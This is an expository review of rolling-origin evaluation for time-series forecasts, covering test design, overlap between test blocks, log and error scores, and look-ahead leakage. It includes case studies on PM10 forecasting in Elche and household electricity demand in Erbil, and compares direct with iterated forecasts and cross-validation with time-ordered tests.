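# Rolling-origin evaluation of time-series forecasts: block length, look-ahead leakage and model choice by predictive likelihood

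## What it means to test a forecast out of sample

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as monthly sales, daily air pollution or the yearly level of a lake. A forecasting model uses the past of such a series, sometimes with other data, to predict its future. Out-of-sample evaluation tests the model on observations that were not used to fit it, and rolling-origin evaluation is a form of this test for time series. The evaluator picks a past date, gives the model only what was known then, records its forecasts and compares them with what happened next. The evaluator then moves to a later date and repeats this. The average score estimates how well the model would have done in practice, and people mostly use it to choose between models.

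### Why a good fit is not enough

A model with adjustable parameters fits some of the noise in a series as well as its regularities. Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, calculated how this affects measured fit in an example with one parameter. The sample average is used to estimate the unknown mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and fit is measured by the sum of squared errors. If the average of 25 draws misses the true mean by 0.2, its sum of squared errors on those draws is 25 × 0.2² = 1 lower than the true mean's. On 25 new draws, its expected sum is 1 higher than the true mean's. The two amounts are equal whatever the size of the miss. With k parameters and a correctly specified likelihood, twice the log-likelihood is on average k higher at the estimated parameter values than at the true ones on the fitted data, and k lower on a new sample of equal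 length.

Choosing between models makes this worse. Among many models of roughly equal merit, the one with the best fit is probably the one that fitted the most noise, which is Hansen's winner's curse. The argument holds even if the process generating the data stays the same between the two samples, though in real series it usually changes.

In a well-known study from finance, Goyal and Welch (2008) re-examined the variables that earlier research had proposed as predictors of stock returns in excess of the return on safe assets. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* summarises the result: the variables' significance in the fitted data was fleeting, and their out-of-sample performance was almost uniformly poor. Makridakis (1991), in *Forecasting in the 21st century*, similarly concluded from the wider forecasting literature that minimising the fitting error is not necessarily the best route to accurate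 forecasts, and that simple models often do as well as sophisticated ones. *Sliding simulation* turned this lesson into a method that runs several models in parallel and picks, for each distance into the future, the one with the best out-of-sample record. On 111 series from the M-Competition, an early forecasting contest, the method beat the contest's best entry by a large margin.

### Why one held-out stretch is fragile

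In a fixed-origin test, the forecaster holds back the last part of the series, fits the model to the rest and scores one set of forecasts. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, see a place for this test in competitions, where the organisers can keep the test data secret and many series with different dates make up for the single split. They find it inadequate for one series because it yields a single forecast for each distance ahead, and the error may reflect something peculiar to that period, such as a holiday season. A guide from the R Project, which maintains the statistical language R, adds that a poor model can beat a better one because the held-out data contain an outlier or a sudden change of level.

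A study that tests forecasts from a single origin can report a very different error depending on the date chosen. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, forecast the consumption of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, from 48 successive Sundays. The absolute error, scaled by the typical error of repeating the value from a week earlier, was 0.49 for forecasts made on 24 November 2024, among the lowest of the year. One week later it was 1.17, the highest of the year, because the heating season had begun abruptly and none of the models predicted it.

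Model rankings also change with the dates used. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) ranked three models at 425 European air-quality stations, using monthly forecasts over two years. Their measure of disagreement between two rankings runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (reversed). Shifting the refitting dates by fifteen days gave a disagreement of 0.230 when both runs forecast the same days, and 0.721 in an earlier version of the experiment where the scored days changed too. Using many dates therefore makes a ranking depend less on any one of them, but two dozen are not enough to remove that dependence.

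### The parts of the design

The forecast origin is the date on which the model produces a forecast, which may use only information available by then. The horizon is the number of periods from the origin to the value being forecast. For a monthly series with an origin in June, the August value has horizon two. Evaluators usually forecast every horizon up to a maximum, H. A test block is a run of consecutive observations held out and scored together, here the H observations after the origin. The step, s, is the number of periods from one origin to the next.

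The estimation window is the stretch of data on which the evaluator fits the model. An expanding window keeps its starting point and grows with each origin. A sliding window drops its oldest observations as new ones arrive. If the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time, old data remain as informative as new data and there is little reason to discard them. If the series is not stationary, a sliding window removes outdated observations but makes the estimates somewhat less precise. Econometricians, including Hansen, call the expanding window "recursive" and the sliding one "rolling", so "rolling" may refer to the window or to the origin.

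Refitting means estimating the parameters again on newer data. Updating means feeding the model new observations while its parameters stay the same. Neupane's study uses both. The statistical models for individual homes were refitted every fourth week and updated in the weeks between. The neural networks were trained once, before the test year, and then only received new data. Three pretrained models were never fitted to these homes, but at each origin they took in up to 512 days of a home's history. A comparison of this kind evaluates each model together with its schedule.

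A gap is a set of observations that the evaluator drops between the fitted data and the test block to weaken the dependence between them. Hewamalage and colleagues describe it as a variant of cross-validation, the family of methods that holds out each part of the data in turn, so that fitted data can lie on both sides of the test block. A gap is less clearly needed when all forecasts run forward in time. The forecaster can then legitimately use the latest observations, so dropping them makes the test harder than the real task, unless the data arrive late.

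### The procedure

For a series of T observations, with a first window of L observations, the evaluator proceeds as follows.

1. Choose the candidate models, the type of window, the refitting schedule and the score, using only data from before the first test block.
2. Set the origin t equal to L.
3. Collect the data that were available at t, and nothing later.
4. If the schedule calls for it, refit each model on observations 1 to t (expanding window) or t − L + 1 to t (sliding window). Otherwise keep the parameters and update the model with whatever has arrived since the last origin.
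5. Forecast observations t + 1 to t + H, and store the forecasts.
6. Score each stored forecast against the value that occurred.
7. Add s to t. If t + H does not exceed T, return to step 3.
8. Average the scores over all origins, separately for each horizon, and compare the models on identical origins and horizons.

Whether a test is out of sample depends mostly on steps 1, 3 and 5. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends fixing every design choice on an earlier development period and leaving forecasts unchanged once the model has issued them. A violation of step 3 is called look-ahead leakage, which includes any way that information from after the origin reaches the forecast.

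The number of origins follows from the loop. The first origin is L. The last must leave H observations to score, so it can be no later than T − H. In steps of s, that allows

floor((T − L − H) / s) + 1

origins, where "floor" means rounding down. Take ten years of monthly data, T = 120, with a first window of L = 60 and forecasts up to H = 12 months ahead. The difference T − L − H is 48. With s = 1 there are 49 origins, months 60 to 108. With s = 12 there are five: months 60, 72, 84, 96 and 108. A gap of g observations takes a further g from the numerator if the first window is to keep its full length.

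The same formula gives the number of origins in published designs. The R Project's worked example has 25 observations, a first origin at 15 and three-step forecasts, which gives eight origins. Neupane had 359 days after the first origin, a 30-day horizon and a seven-day step, which gives 48.

Some evaluators move the forecast origin past T − H and let the last blocks shrink. In the R Project's version, the eight origins run from 17 to 24 and produce eight one-step forecasts, seven two-step forecasts and six three-step forecasts. This saves data in a short series, but the averages for different horizons no longer cover the same origins.

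### Why 49 forecasts are not 49 tests

With s = 1, the monthly example yields 49 × 12 = 588 pairs of forecast and outcome, but only 60 months lie after the first origin. Neighbouring blocks share eleven of their twelve months. An outlier in month 90 therefore appears in twelve blocks, and if a model happens to handle it well, its score benefits twelve times.

Keeping only the twelve-month-ahead forecasts removes the repetition, since each has its own target month, but the errors are still related. The error in a forecast from month 60 for month 72 comes from unforeseen events in months 61 to 72, and eleven of those months also affect the forecast from month 61 for month 73. In general, according to Ashley (2003), *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, the errors of even an optimal forecast h periods ahead follow a moving average of order h − 1, so errors from origins less than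 h periods apart can be correlated.

A random walk shows how much overlap between forecast periods can reduce the information in the errors. Each value equals the previous one plus an independent shock, and the best forecast is the persistence forecast, that the next values will equal the last one observed. Twelve-month errors from neighbouring origins then have a correlation of 11/12. If the shocks are normal, the average of all 49 squared errors is about as uncertain as an average of six or seven independent ones. The five origins at s = 12 would have given five independent errors. At a horizon of one month, the errors of this forecast share no shocks, so all 49 are independent.

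A small step between origins seems a better default than a long one, even if the blocks overlap, as long as the overlap is allowed for when judging differences. A step of twelve months puts every origin in the same calendar month, so a horizon of one always means, say, January. Neupane's weekly step had a similar effect. Every origin was a Sunday, and the error peaked at horizons of 5, 12, 19 and 26 days, which were all Fridays, when household consumption is higher and less regular. A careless reader could conclude that forecasting five days ahead is harder than forecasting six days ahead.

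Even without overlap, test samples are often too short. In Ashley's simulations, a 20% reduction in mean squared error typically needed more than 100 test observations to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Three scores

For an outcome y and a forecast f, the squared error is (y − f)² and the absolute error is |y − f|. Squaring gives large misses more weight. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error. This difference matters for skewed data such as household electricity use, which has a long upper tail. When Neupane trained decision-tree models on squared error, 57% of outcomes fell below what was supposed to be the median. Training on absolute error reduced the share to 51%.

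Both scores need only a single number as the forecast. The log score needs a whole probability distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred, and higher is better. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d it equals

−½ log(2πd²) − (y − m)² / (2d²).

The first term penalises a wide distribution. The second penalises a miss, and does so more severely when the distribution is narrow.

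Suppose two models forecast next month's sales with normal distributions, both with mean 100. The narrow forecast has a standard deviation of 5, and the wide forecast has a standard deviation of 10.

| Outcome | Squared error, both | Absolute error, both | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 16 | 4 | −2.85 | −3.30 |
| 115 | 225 | 15 | −7.03 | −4.35 |

Squared and absolute error are the same for both models whatever the outcome. The log score is higher for the narrow forecast if sales come within about 6.8 of 100, and higher for the wide one otherwise. At 104 the narrow forecast scores 0.45 higher than the wide one, and at 115 it scores 2.68 lower, so it takes about six outcomes like the first to offset one like the second. A few months with large errors can therefore decide a comparison by log score. The score has no meaning by itself because it changes with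 the units of measurement, but the difference between two models' scores on the same outcomes doesn't depend on the units.

The predictive likelihood is the density that a model assigns to later data before those data are observed. When the model forecasts one step at a time, using all earlier outcomes for each forecast, its log scores add up to the log of the predictive likelihood.

### Where the method came from

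Hewamalage and colleagues count Armstrong and Grohman (1972), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, among the first to describe a rolling origin. Using data up to the end of 1962, Armstrong and Grohman forecast air travel within the United States for each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figures for 1963 and forecast 1964 to 1968, and so on until the last origin, 1967. That makes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 forecasts. One model extrapolated the growth rate of the latest ten years, which is a sliding window. An econometric model based on prices, incomes and other causes took in new data but kept its parameters fixed, which is updating. The third set of forecasts came from experts at the Federal Aviation Administration.

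The average percentage errors were 5.8 for the econometric model, 19.3 for the extrapolation and 28.1 for the experts. Armstrong and Grohman tested the differences as 21 matched pairs and found them significant at the 1% level. But the 21 forecasts cover only six years, and six of them are for 1968. The experts' forecasts were always too low, so their errors look more like one misjudged boom, forecast from six origins, than 21 separate failures. The differences are large enough to make the ranking believable, but the significance level is not reliable because the test treats these related errors as independent.

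Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, brought the idea into statistical theory as the "prequential" (predictive sequential) approach, which judges a method by comparing its one-step-ahead forecasts with the outcomes as they arrive. The abstract of *Prequential Analysis*, a later tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, explains the advantage over cross-validation. Both approaches keep an observation from contributing to its own forecast, but only cross-validation lets two observations each help to forecast the other.

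The practical choices waited longer for a systematic treatment. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, complained that researchers had argued over error measures and the selection of series without analysing how to set up the test itself, which made studies hard to replicate. Tashman's list of design choices covers:

- the rule for splitting the series
- a fixed or a rolling origin
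- updating or refitting
- a fixed or a sliding window
- one test period or several
- the use of multiple series
- the design of forecasting competitions

For a single series, Tashman recommended rolling the origin, refitting the model and using several test periods. Few forecasting programs of the time could do this adequately. Today it takes one line of R. The function in the R Project's *Time series cross-validation* accepts any forecasting method, along with a horizon and a window length, and uses a sliding window only if the user asks for one. Refitting is now the hardest of the three recommendations to follow. Hewamalage and colleagues note that machine-learning practitioners mostly update their models and retrain them only occasionally, because refitting at every origin is not feasible on fine-grained data, such as readings taken every five minutes.

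## Air pollution in Elche: one split against 47 monthly folds

PM10 means airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. European law limits how often the daily average may exceed 50 micrograms per cubic metre, so cities want forecasts early enough to restrict traffic or warn residents. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) compares three ways of forecasting PM10 one to seven days ahead. It uses 2,350 daily averages from 2017 to 2024 from one monitoring station in Elche, in south-eastern Spain. The mean was 20.1 micrograms, but the maximum was 218.3, because dust from the Sahara sometimes reaches the city.

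The persistence forecast, the simplest of the three, repeats the last observed value for all seven days. SARIMA (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average) is a classical statistical model that forecasts from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. The version used in Elche works with differences from the value one week earlier. XGBoost is a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It can represent nonlinear relationships that SARIMA can't.

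García Crespi and colleagues score each model by its skill relative to persistence, separately for each horizon:

skill = 1 − (error of the model) / (error of persistence).

A skill of 0.25 means the model's error is a quarter smaller than that of persistence. Zero means no improvement, and a negative value means the model did worse. Skill can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. Murphy (1992) writes in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that the usual benchmark for skill scores is either persistence or climatology, the long-run average.

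### The two tests

For the first test, García Crespi and colleagues trained XGBoost once, on 1,645 days from 2017 to 2022, and scored it on 325 days of 2023. Its skill was between 0.231 and 0.299 at every horizon.

The second test was a rolling-origin evaluation with monthly folds, each consisting of one test month and the data before it. The estimation window initially covered 2017–2019 and then expanded. The test months ran from 2020 to 2023, and 47 of them had enough data to score. XGBoost's mean skill at one day was now −0.192, and it did no better than persistence in 34 of the 47 months. Its mean skill was close to zero at two to four days and reached 0.067 to 0.137 at five to seven days. SARIMA's mean skill was positive and higher than XGBoost's at every horizon, ranging from 0.027 at one day to 0.203 at six days.

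### Whether the ranking reversed

The evidence that the rolling evaluation reversed a ranking concerns only XGBoost and persistence, and it is clear only at one day ahead. García Crespi and colleagues conclude that the ranking reversed, but they report no single-split result for SARIMA, so they can't show that its ranking against XGBoost changed.

Even that change may not come from the rolling procedure. The single split covers 2023, while the folds also cover 2020 to 2022, including the pandemic restrictions. XGBoost also had less than half as much training data in the first folds as in the single split. The station recorded only 51.2% of days in 2017 but more than 92% from 2020 onwards, which leaves at most about 670 usable days for 2017–2019. The shortage probably reduces the accuracy of a flexible model like XGBoost more than that of a SARIMA model with a handful of parameters. Comparing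 the two procedures on 2023 alone would show how much of the change is due to the different test years, but the study does not do this.

The models may also have had different information. García Crespi and colleagues updated SARIMA within each fold without refitting it. They mention no such updating for XGBoost and describe the inputs only as local PM10 history and "associated covariates". If XGBoost's inputs stopped at the start of the month instead of moving forward every day, SARIMA had more recent data and the comparison was unfair.

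In another mismatch, the paper's pseudocode gives the models data up to day t − 1 but lets persistence use the value of day t. To see how much one day can matter, suppose that values one day apart have a correlation of 0.7, values two days apart 0.7², and so on. Measured by root mean squared error, the best possible forecast of tomorrow then has a skill over persistence of 0.08 if it uses today's value and −0.13 if it has data only up to yesterday. At seven days the skill is 0.26 either way. An ideal model that lacked the latest day of data would thus lose to persistence at one day and beat it at seven, much as XGBoost did. It is unclear whether the experiments followed the pseudocode here, and checking would require the code.

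### Averaging skill over months

The sign of XGBoost's one-day result could also depend on how the monthly results are combined. Take one calm month and one dusty month with equal numbers of forecasts:

| | Mean absolute error, model | Mean absolute error, persistence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm month | 2 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Dusty month | 5 | 10 | +0.50 |
| Mean of the two skills | | | −0.25 |
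| Skill from the summed errors | 7 | 11 | +0.36 |

Over the two months, the model's total error is 36% smaller than persistence's, but its mean skill is negative. In the calm month persistence is almost right, so even a small absolute error by the model produces a large negative skill score.

Richling, Grieger and Rust (2023), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, show that for errors that are simple averages, such as the mean squared error, the overall skill is exactly a weighted sum of the skills in the subsets. Each subset's weight is its share of the benchmark's total error. In the table the weights are 1/11 and 10/11. One of their invented examples has a skill of 0.58 in the first half of the data and 0.08 in the second. The overall skill is only 0.13, because the benchmark's error is about ten times larger in the second half.

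The Elche pseudocode pools the errors over all origins before taking the ratio, but the published results are means of the monthly skills, so XGBoost's pooled one-day skill could be positive. Under either method, XGBoost failed to beat persistence one day ahead in 34 of the 47 months. Pooled skill seems the better measure for choosing a model to run for years, because it reflects the total error. With squared errors, however, one dust episode can decide the pooled result, so the number of months won is worth reporting too.

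### Choosing the horizon

Skill relative to persistence tends to rise with the horizon because persistence gets worse. If a series is stationary and values h days apart have correlation r, the mean squared error of persistence at horizon h is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the series. Always predicting the long-run mean gives a mean squared error equal to the variance, so the mean is the better forecast once r falls below 0.5. As r approaches zero, the mean's skill relative to persistence, measured by root mean squared error, approaches 1 − 1/√2, or 0.29.

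SARIMA's skill of about 0.2 at six and seven days may therefore be no better than a constant forecast's. García Crespi and colleagues acknowledge that persistence may not be the strongest simple benchmark at longer horizons. A fairer test would compare SARIMA with the better of persistence and the seasonal average at each horizon, or with a weighted mix of the two.

They summarise each model by its "predictability horizon", the longest horizon at which its skill is positive. This is seven days for both SARIMA and XGBoost, although XGBoost did worse than persistence at one day. They therefore advise reading the predictability horizon together with the skill at every horizon. XGBoost's mean skill over the seven horizons is no more informative, because it is slightly above zero and hides the loss at one day and the gains at five to seven.

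The order of two serious models can change with the horizon too. In a study of household electricity in Erbil, Neupane compared LightGBM, a tree method similar to XGBoost, with exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average that gives recent days more weight. One day ahead, LightGBM's error was 0.792 of the error from repeating last week's values, while exponential smoothing's was lower, at 0.763. Averaged over days 1 to 30, LightGBM had the lower error, at 0.808 against 0.824. The averages do not show on which day LightGBM became more accurate, and they are a poor guide to the next-day forecast, which makes up only one thirtieth of them.

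The forecast horizon should match the decision that depends on the forecast. If a city decides today whether to restrict traffic tomorrow, the one-day score matters most, and a good weekly average can't replace it. The horizon, like the rest of the design, should be chosen in advance, because most models will look good at one of the seven horizons.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

A model's ranking at long horizons also depends on how it produces forecasts several periods ahead. An iterated forecast applies a one-period-ahead model repeatedly, treating each prediction as an observation when making the next, until it reaches the desired horizon. A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, fitted to predict the value h periods ahead from the data available at the origin.

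Suppose values one period apart have a correlation of 0.5 and values two periods apart have a correlation of 0.4. A linear model that uses only the latest value predicts that half of that value's deviation from the mean will remain after one period. Iterating the model gives 0.5² = 0.25 after two periods. A direct model estimates the two-period relation and gives 0.4, which is the best value for a forecast of this form. The iterated forecast is biased here because the one-period model leaves out some of the dependence. If the one-period model were correct, both methods would estimate the same value, and the iterated method would do so more precisely.

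In a rolling evaluation, a direct model trained at origin t must use only examples whose outcomes date from t or earlier, so their inputs must date from t − h or earlier. Splitting the examples by input date instead lets outcomes from the test block into the training data.

Theorists tended to favour direct forecasts, since simple models are rarely correct. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, compared the two approaches on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. Starting in 1979, they refitted linear models each month on an expanding window and forecast from that month. The table gives the mean squared error of the direct forecasts divided by that of the iterated forecasts, averaged over the series, so values above 1 favour iteration. AIC and BIC are rules that choose how many past months the model uses by weighing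 fit against complexity, and BIC tends to choose fewer.

| Past months in the model | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

The differences are small up to a year ahead, and at two years iterated forecasts are more accurate in every row. The main exception was a group of 35 series on prices, wages and money. Direct forecasts of these series had a ratio of 0.87 at twelve months ahead when the model used four past months, and 1.00 when it used twelve. The shorter models had left out information that mattered for these series, and adding it removed the advantage of direct forecasting.

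The result depends partly on the period. McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, confirmed it on 121 similar series over the original years. For most of their forecasts they assumed the future path of another variable was known, but ordinary forecasts gave a similar pattern. Direct forecasts did better when they forecast 2003–2016 instead, and better still when the models used only data from 1984 onwards, a calmer period for the US economy. The direct method's errors for prices, wages and money were then often at least 20% smaller, especially at long horizons.

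Marcellino and colleagues suggested that direct forecasts improve as the estimation window grows, because their estimates become more precise. The gains on the shorter window from 1984 suggest that precision is not the whole explanation. McCracken and McGillicuddy also found less evidence of misspecified models in the calmer period, so the usual argument for direct forecasts does not explain the gains either.

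Iteration can also fail because a model is nonlinear. In a linear model, feeding in the expected next value gives the correct expected value for the period after it. In a nonlinear model it generally doesn't, because the average of the outputs differs from the output at the average input. *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Kim, Lee and Song, 2026) tested iteration on Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model that normally predicts the whole horizon at once. Making it predict 16 periods at a time and feeding the results back raised its error by 3.1% on average over 100 forecasting tasks. On the 19 tasks with the longest horizons the increase was 10.7%, and error rose on every task.

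Iteration does not always hurt nonlinear models, however. Neupane iterated LightGBM forecasts day by day for 30 days, and they worsened less at long horizons than forecasts from neural networks that predicted all 30 days directly. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, explain one way this can happen. Applying a nonlinear model twice can produce a more complex function than the model could represent in one step. When they used very small neural networks to forecast two steps ahead, the iterated forecasts had lower average error but varied more between training runs. Green, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Stratify*, compared many multi-step forecasting strategies on 18 data sets with five types of model and found none consistently best.

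*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, treats the choice between direct and iterated forecasts as part of model selection. A rolling evaluation can compare the two like any other pair of candidates, but a small advantage on earlier data may not hold on later data. For each of 66 tasks, Kim and colleagues used scores on earlier data to choose between one-shot prediction and three fixed forms of iteration. Iteration looked best on 17 tasks, but on the later test data it beat one-shot prediction on seven of them and lost on the other ten.

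## Sixty-two real series: cross-validation against tests in time order

The first monthly folds in the Elche study had little training data because each used only the data before its test month. Cross-validation avoids this shortage by also training the model on observations that come after the test data.

Researchers disagree about whether cross-validation is a fair test of a forecasting model. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross validation for time series predictor evaluation*, reported that forecasters usually reserved the end of each series for testing, while machine-learning researchers often used cross-validation and paid little attention to its assumptions, which time series violate. Critics object that cross-validation can train a model on data from after the test period, which a forecaster would not have. Its defenders reply that the test is meant to estimate an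 error, and an unrealistic procedure may still give the better estimate.

### Ways of dividing a series

An autoregressive model predicts each value from the p values before it, called lags. To fit one with machine-learning software, the analyst turns the series into a table. With p = 2, the first row has observations 1 and 2 as inputs and observation 3 as the target. The next row has observations 2 and 3 as inputs and observation 4 as the target. The evaluation method determines which rows the model is fitted to and which it is scored on.

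Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared eleven evaluation methods. The table lists nine of them with the settings from the study, which used ten folds or repetitions. The other two score one observation at a time and then add it to the fitted data, one with an expanding window and the other with a sliding window.

| Method | Rows scored | Rows fitted |
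|---|---|---|
| K-fold (shuffled) cross-validation | A random tenth | All the others |
| Modified cross-validation | A random tenth | The others, except those close in time to a scored row |
| Blocked cross-validation | A test block of a tenth | All the others, before and after |
| hv-blocked cross-validation | A test block of a tenth | The others, except a gap on each side of the block |
| Single holdout | The last 30% | The first 70% |
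| Repeated holdout | 10% after a random date | The 60% before that date |
| Sequential blocks, expanding window | The next block | All earlier blocks |
| Sequential blocks, sliding window | The next block | Recent blocks only |
| Sequential blocks with a gap | The next block but one | All blocks before the skipped one |

Repeated holdout is a rolling-origin evaluation with randomly chosen origins. The modified and hv-blocked methods both keep rows that resemble the scored ones out of the fit, but the modified method removes many more rows. With 200 rows, ten folds and a gap of five rows, the hv-blocked method scores 20 rows and drops ten, which leaves 85% of the rows for fitting. The modified method drops five rows on each side of every scored row, and since the scored rows are scattered over the whole series, only about 31% remain.

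### The case for cross-validation

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, argue that ordinary K-fold cross-validation, shuffling included, is usable for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. To see why, write each value as μ + ε, where μ is the best possible forecast from the past and ε is the unpredictable remainder. If a model fitted without that row forecasts m, its squared error is

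(μ + ε − m)² = ε² + (μ − m)² + 2ε(μ − m).

The first term averages to the variance of the noise, which is the same for every model. The second shows how far the model is from the best forecast, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The third averages to zero if the fitted rows carry no information about ε. In a purely autoregressive model with enough lags, the past affects the target only through the inputs. The remaining noise is uncorrelated with the noise in other rows, so fitting the model to later rows seems harmless.

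The restriction to autoregressive models matters. Suppose the series is a random walk whose daily shocks have variance 1, and a flexible model uses the date as an input. If Tuesday is missing from the fitted data, the model can average Monday and Wednesday, with an error variance of ½. A real forecast of Tuesday, made on Monday, has an error variance of at least 1. Shuffled cross-validation could therefore understate the variance of the model's forecast errors by half.

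An autoregressive model with too few lags also fails the condition, because its errors remain correlated over time. The cross-validation function described in R Documentation's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* therefore runs a Ljung–Box test for this correlation. If the test is significant, the cross-validated error may be too low and the user should disregard it.

Bergmeir and colleagues supported the argument by simulating three stationary processes, with 1,000 trials of each and 200 values per series. According to Cerqueira and colleagues' summary of the results, cross-validation estimated the forecast error more accurately than a single holdout did, provided the model was correctly specified. One likely reason is that cross-validation scores every row, while holding out the last 30% of a series scores only 60 values.

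Cerqueira and colleagues object that this comparison is tilted against the holdout, because cross-validation averages the errors from several folds while the holdout has only one test period. They also point out that the evidence came from stationary series, most of them artificial.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes the theory itself. The third term in the formula need not average to zero, even if the fitted model is the true one and no error can be predicted from earlier ones. The error ε is part of today's value, which is an input in tomorrow's row. If the evaluator fits the model to tomorrow's row, ε affects the estimated parameters and therefore the forecast m. Lusompa demonstrates this for a model with one lag and notes that the problem disappears for the last observation, which has no later rows. A one-step forecast in a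 rolling-origin evaluation is always for the observation just after the fitted data, so it avoids this bias too.

Lusompa's objection is correct, but it may not matter much in practice. The bias shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer, and the note does not calculate its size for any series. In the simulations with 200 values, the bias was evidently too small to cancel cross-validation's advantage over a single holdout. But it can differ between models, which could change which one scores best.

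Forecasts several periods ahead pose a more serious problem, because their errors are correlated when the forecast periods overlap, so the condition of uncorrelated errors generally fails. *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection* (Hansen, 2010) shows that leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single observation, then gives a biased estimate of the forecast error. The evaluator should at least drop the fitted rows whose target periods overlap those of the scored rows, a step finance researchers call purging.

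### The tests on real series

Cerqueira and colleagues collected 62 real series, including water consumption in Porto, air quality in an Italian city, hospital energy use, share prices and river flows. Most had about 950 to 3,000 observations, recorded daily or more often. The researchers set aside the last 30% of each series and applied each of the eleven methods to the first 70% to estimate the error of a one-step forecasting model. The main model was Cubist, a machine-learning method that combines decision rules with linear regressions.

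To find the actual error, they fitted the model to all of the first 70% of each series and tested it on the rest. They measured each method's accuracy by the absolute difference between its estimated error and the actual error, and used the sign of the difference to tell whether the method was too optimistic. They then ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks.

On simulated series, the results broadly agreed with those of Bergmeir and colleagues. Cross-validation generally beat the single holdout on all three processes. But sequential blocks with a gap, a method Bergmeir and colleagues had not tested, did best on a process with three lags.

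The real series gave a different result, which changed again in the journal version of the study. For that version, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020) kept 25 of the original series and added 149 from a public database, all with at least 500 observations.

| | 2019 preprint | 2020 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Real series | 62 | 174 |
| Stationary / non-stationary | 31 / 31 | 97 / 77 |
| Best on stationary series | Shuffled cross-validation, then repeated holdout | Blocked cross-validation |
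| Best on non-stationary series | Single and repeated holdout | Repeated holdout, then blocked methods |
| Shuffled cross-validation on non-stationary series | Among the worst | Worst |

On stationary series, shuffled cross-validation was the best method in the preprint but one of the two worst in the journal version, so anyone relying on the preprint would take away the wrong advice. Both versions recommended repeated holdout for non-stationary series, despite the change of data. The journal version also found repeated holdout better than a single holdout on both kinds of series, which is consistent with Tashman's advice to use several test periods.

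These average ranks do not show how large the differences are, and the ranks varied widely from series to series. The "actual" error comes from a single stretch at the end of each series, so it is as fragile as any single split, though averaging over 174 series reduces this problem. The preprint also uses the label "stationary" loosely. A series qualifies if, after any trend is removed, a statistical test finds no significant change in the remaining fluctuations, and nine of ten aerospace share prices meet this standard.

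The methods disagree partly because they estimate the errors of different forecasting routines. In the journal version, most methods overestimated the error. The exceptions were shuffled and modified cross-validation and the two methods that add one observation at a time. Those last two refit the model after each addition, while the actual error came from a model fitted once. Their estimates might have been about right for a forecaster who refitted after every observation.

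### When the series changes

A trend can mislead cross-validation. Suppose a series rises by 1 each year, from 1 in year 1 to 10 in year 10, and the model forecasts the average of the data it has. For year 11 it forecasts 5.5, which is 5.5 too low. Leaving out each year in turn gives an average error of only 2.8, because most of the omitted years lie between years used to fit the model. A rolling-origin evaluation with an expanding window gives an average error of 3.0, which is only slightly closer to the true error. But its errors rise steadily from 1 to 5, so looking at them in order shows that the model is getting worse.

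Real changes are usually less obvious. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) compared eight validation methods on simulated autoregressive processes whose parameters changed slowly. Cross-validation had the lowest errors when nothing changed. As the changes grew stronger, its errors increased fastest, and methods that kept the time order did better. When the changes were very strong, testing on only the last block gave the least variable estimates.

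Schnaubelt then repeated the comparison on daily prices of the shares in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1990 to 2015. Shuffled cross-validation was again the worst, and methods that kept the data in time order were the best. The difference was around 10% of the estimated error, which could easily change whether a trading model looks worth using.

According to the econometrician Kunst, these results arise because cross-validation gives early and late observations equal weight, while a test at the end of the series emphasises the period most like the future. The disadvantage of such a test is that the decision rests on few observations.

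*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) supports the emphasis on recent errors in a related problem, using past forecast errors to decide how wide a prediction interval should be. On six real series and 93 from the M4 forecasting competition, intervals based on the most recent errors beat those based on the full history in 86% of comparisons. The median improvement was 12.3% on a score that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. Halkiewicz did not test cross-validation, but the result suggests that old errors are often a poor guide to new ones, even when they come from genuine forecasts.

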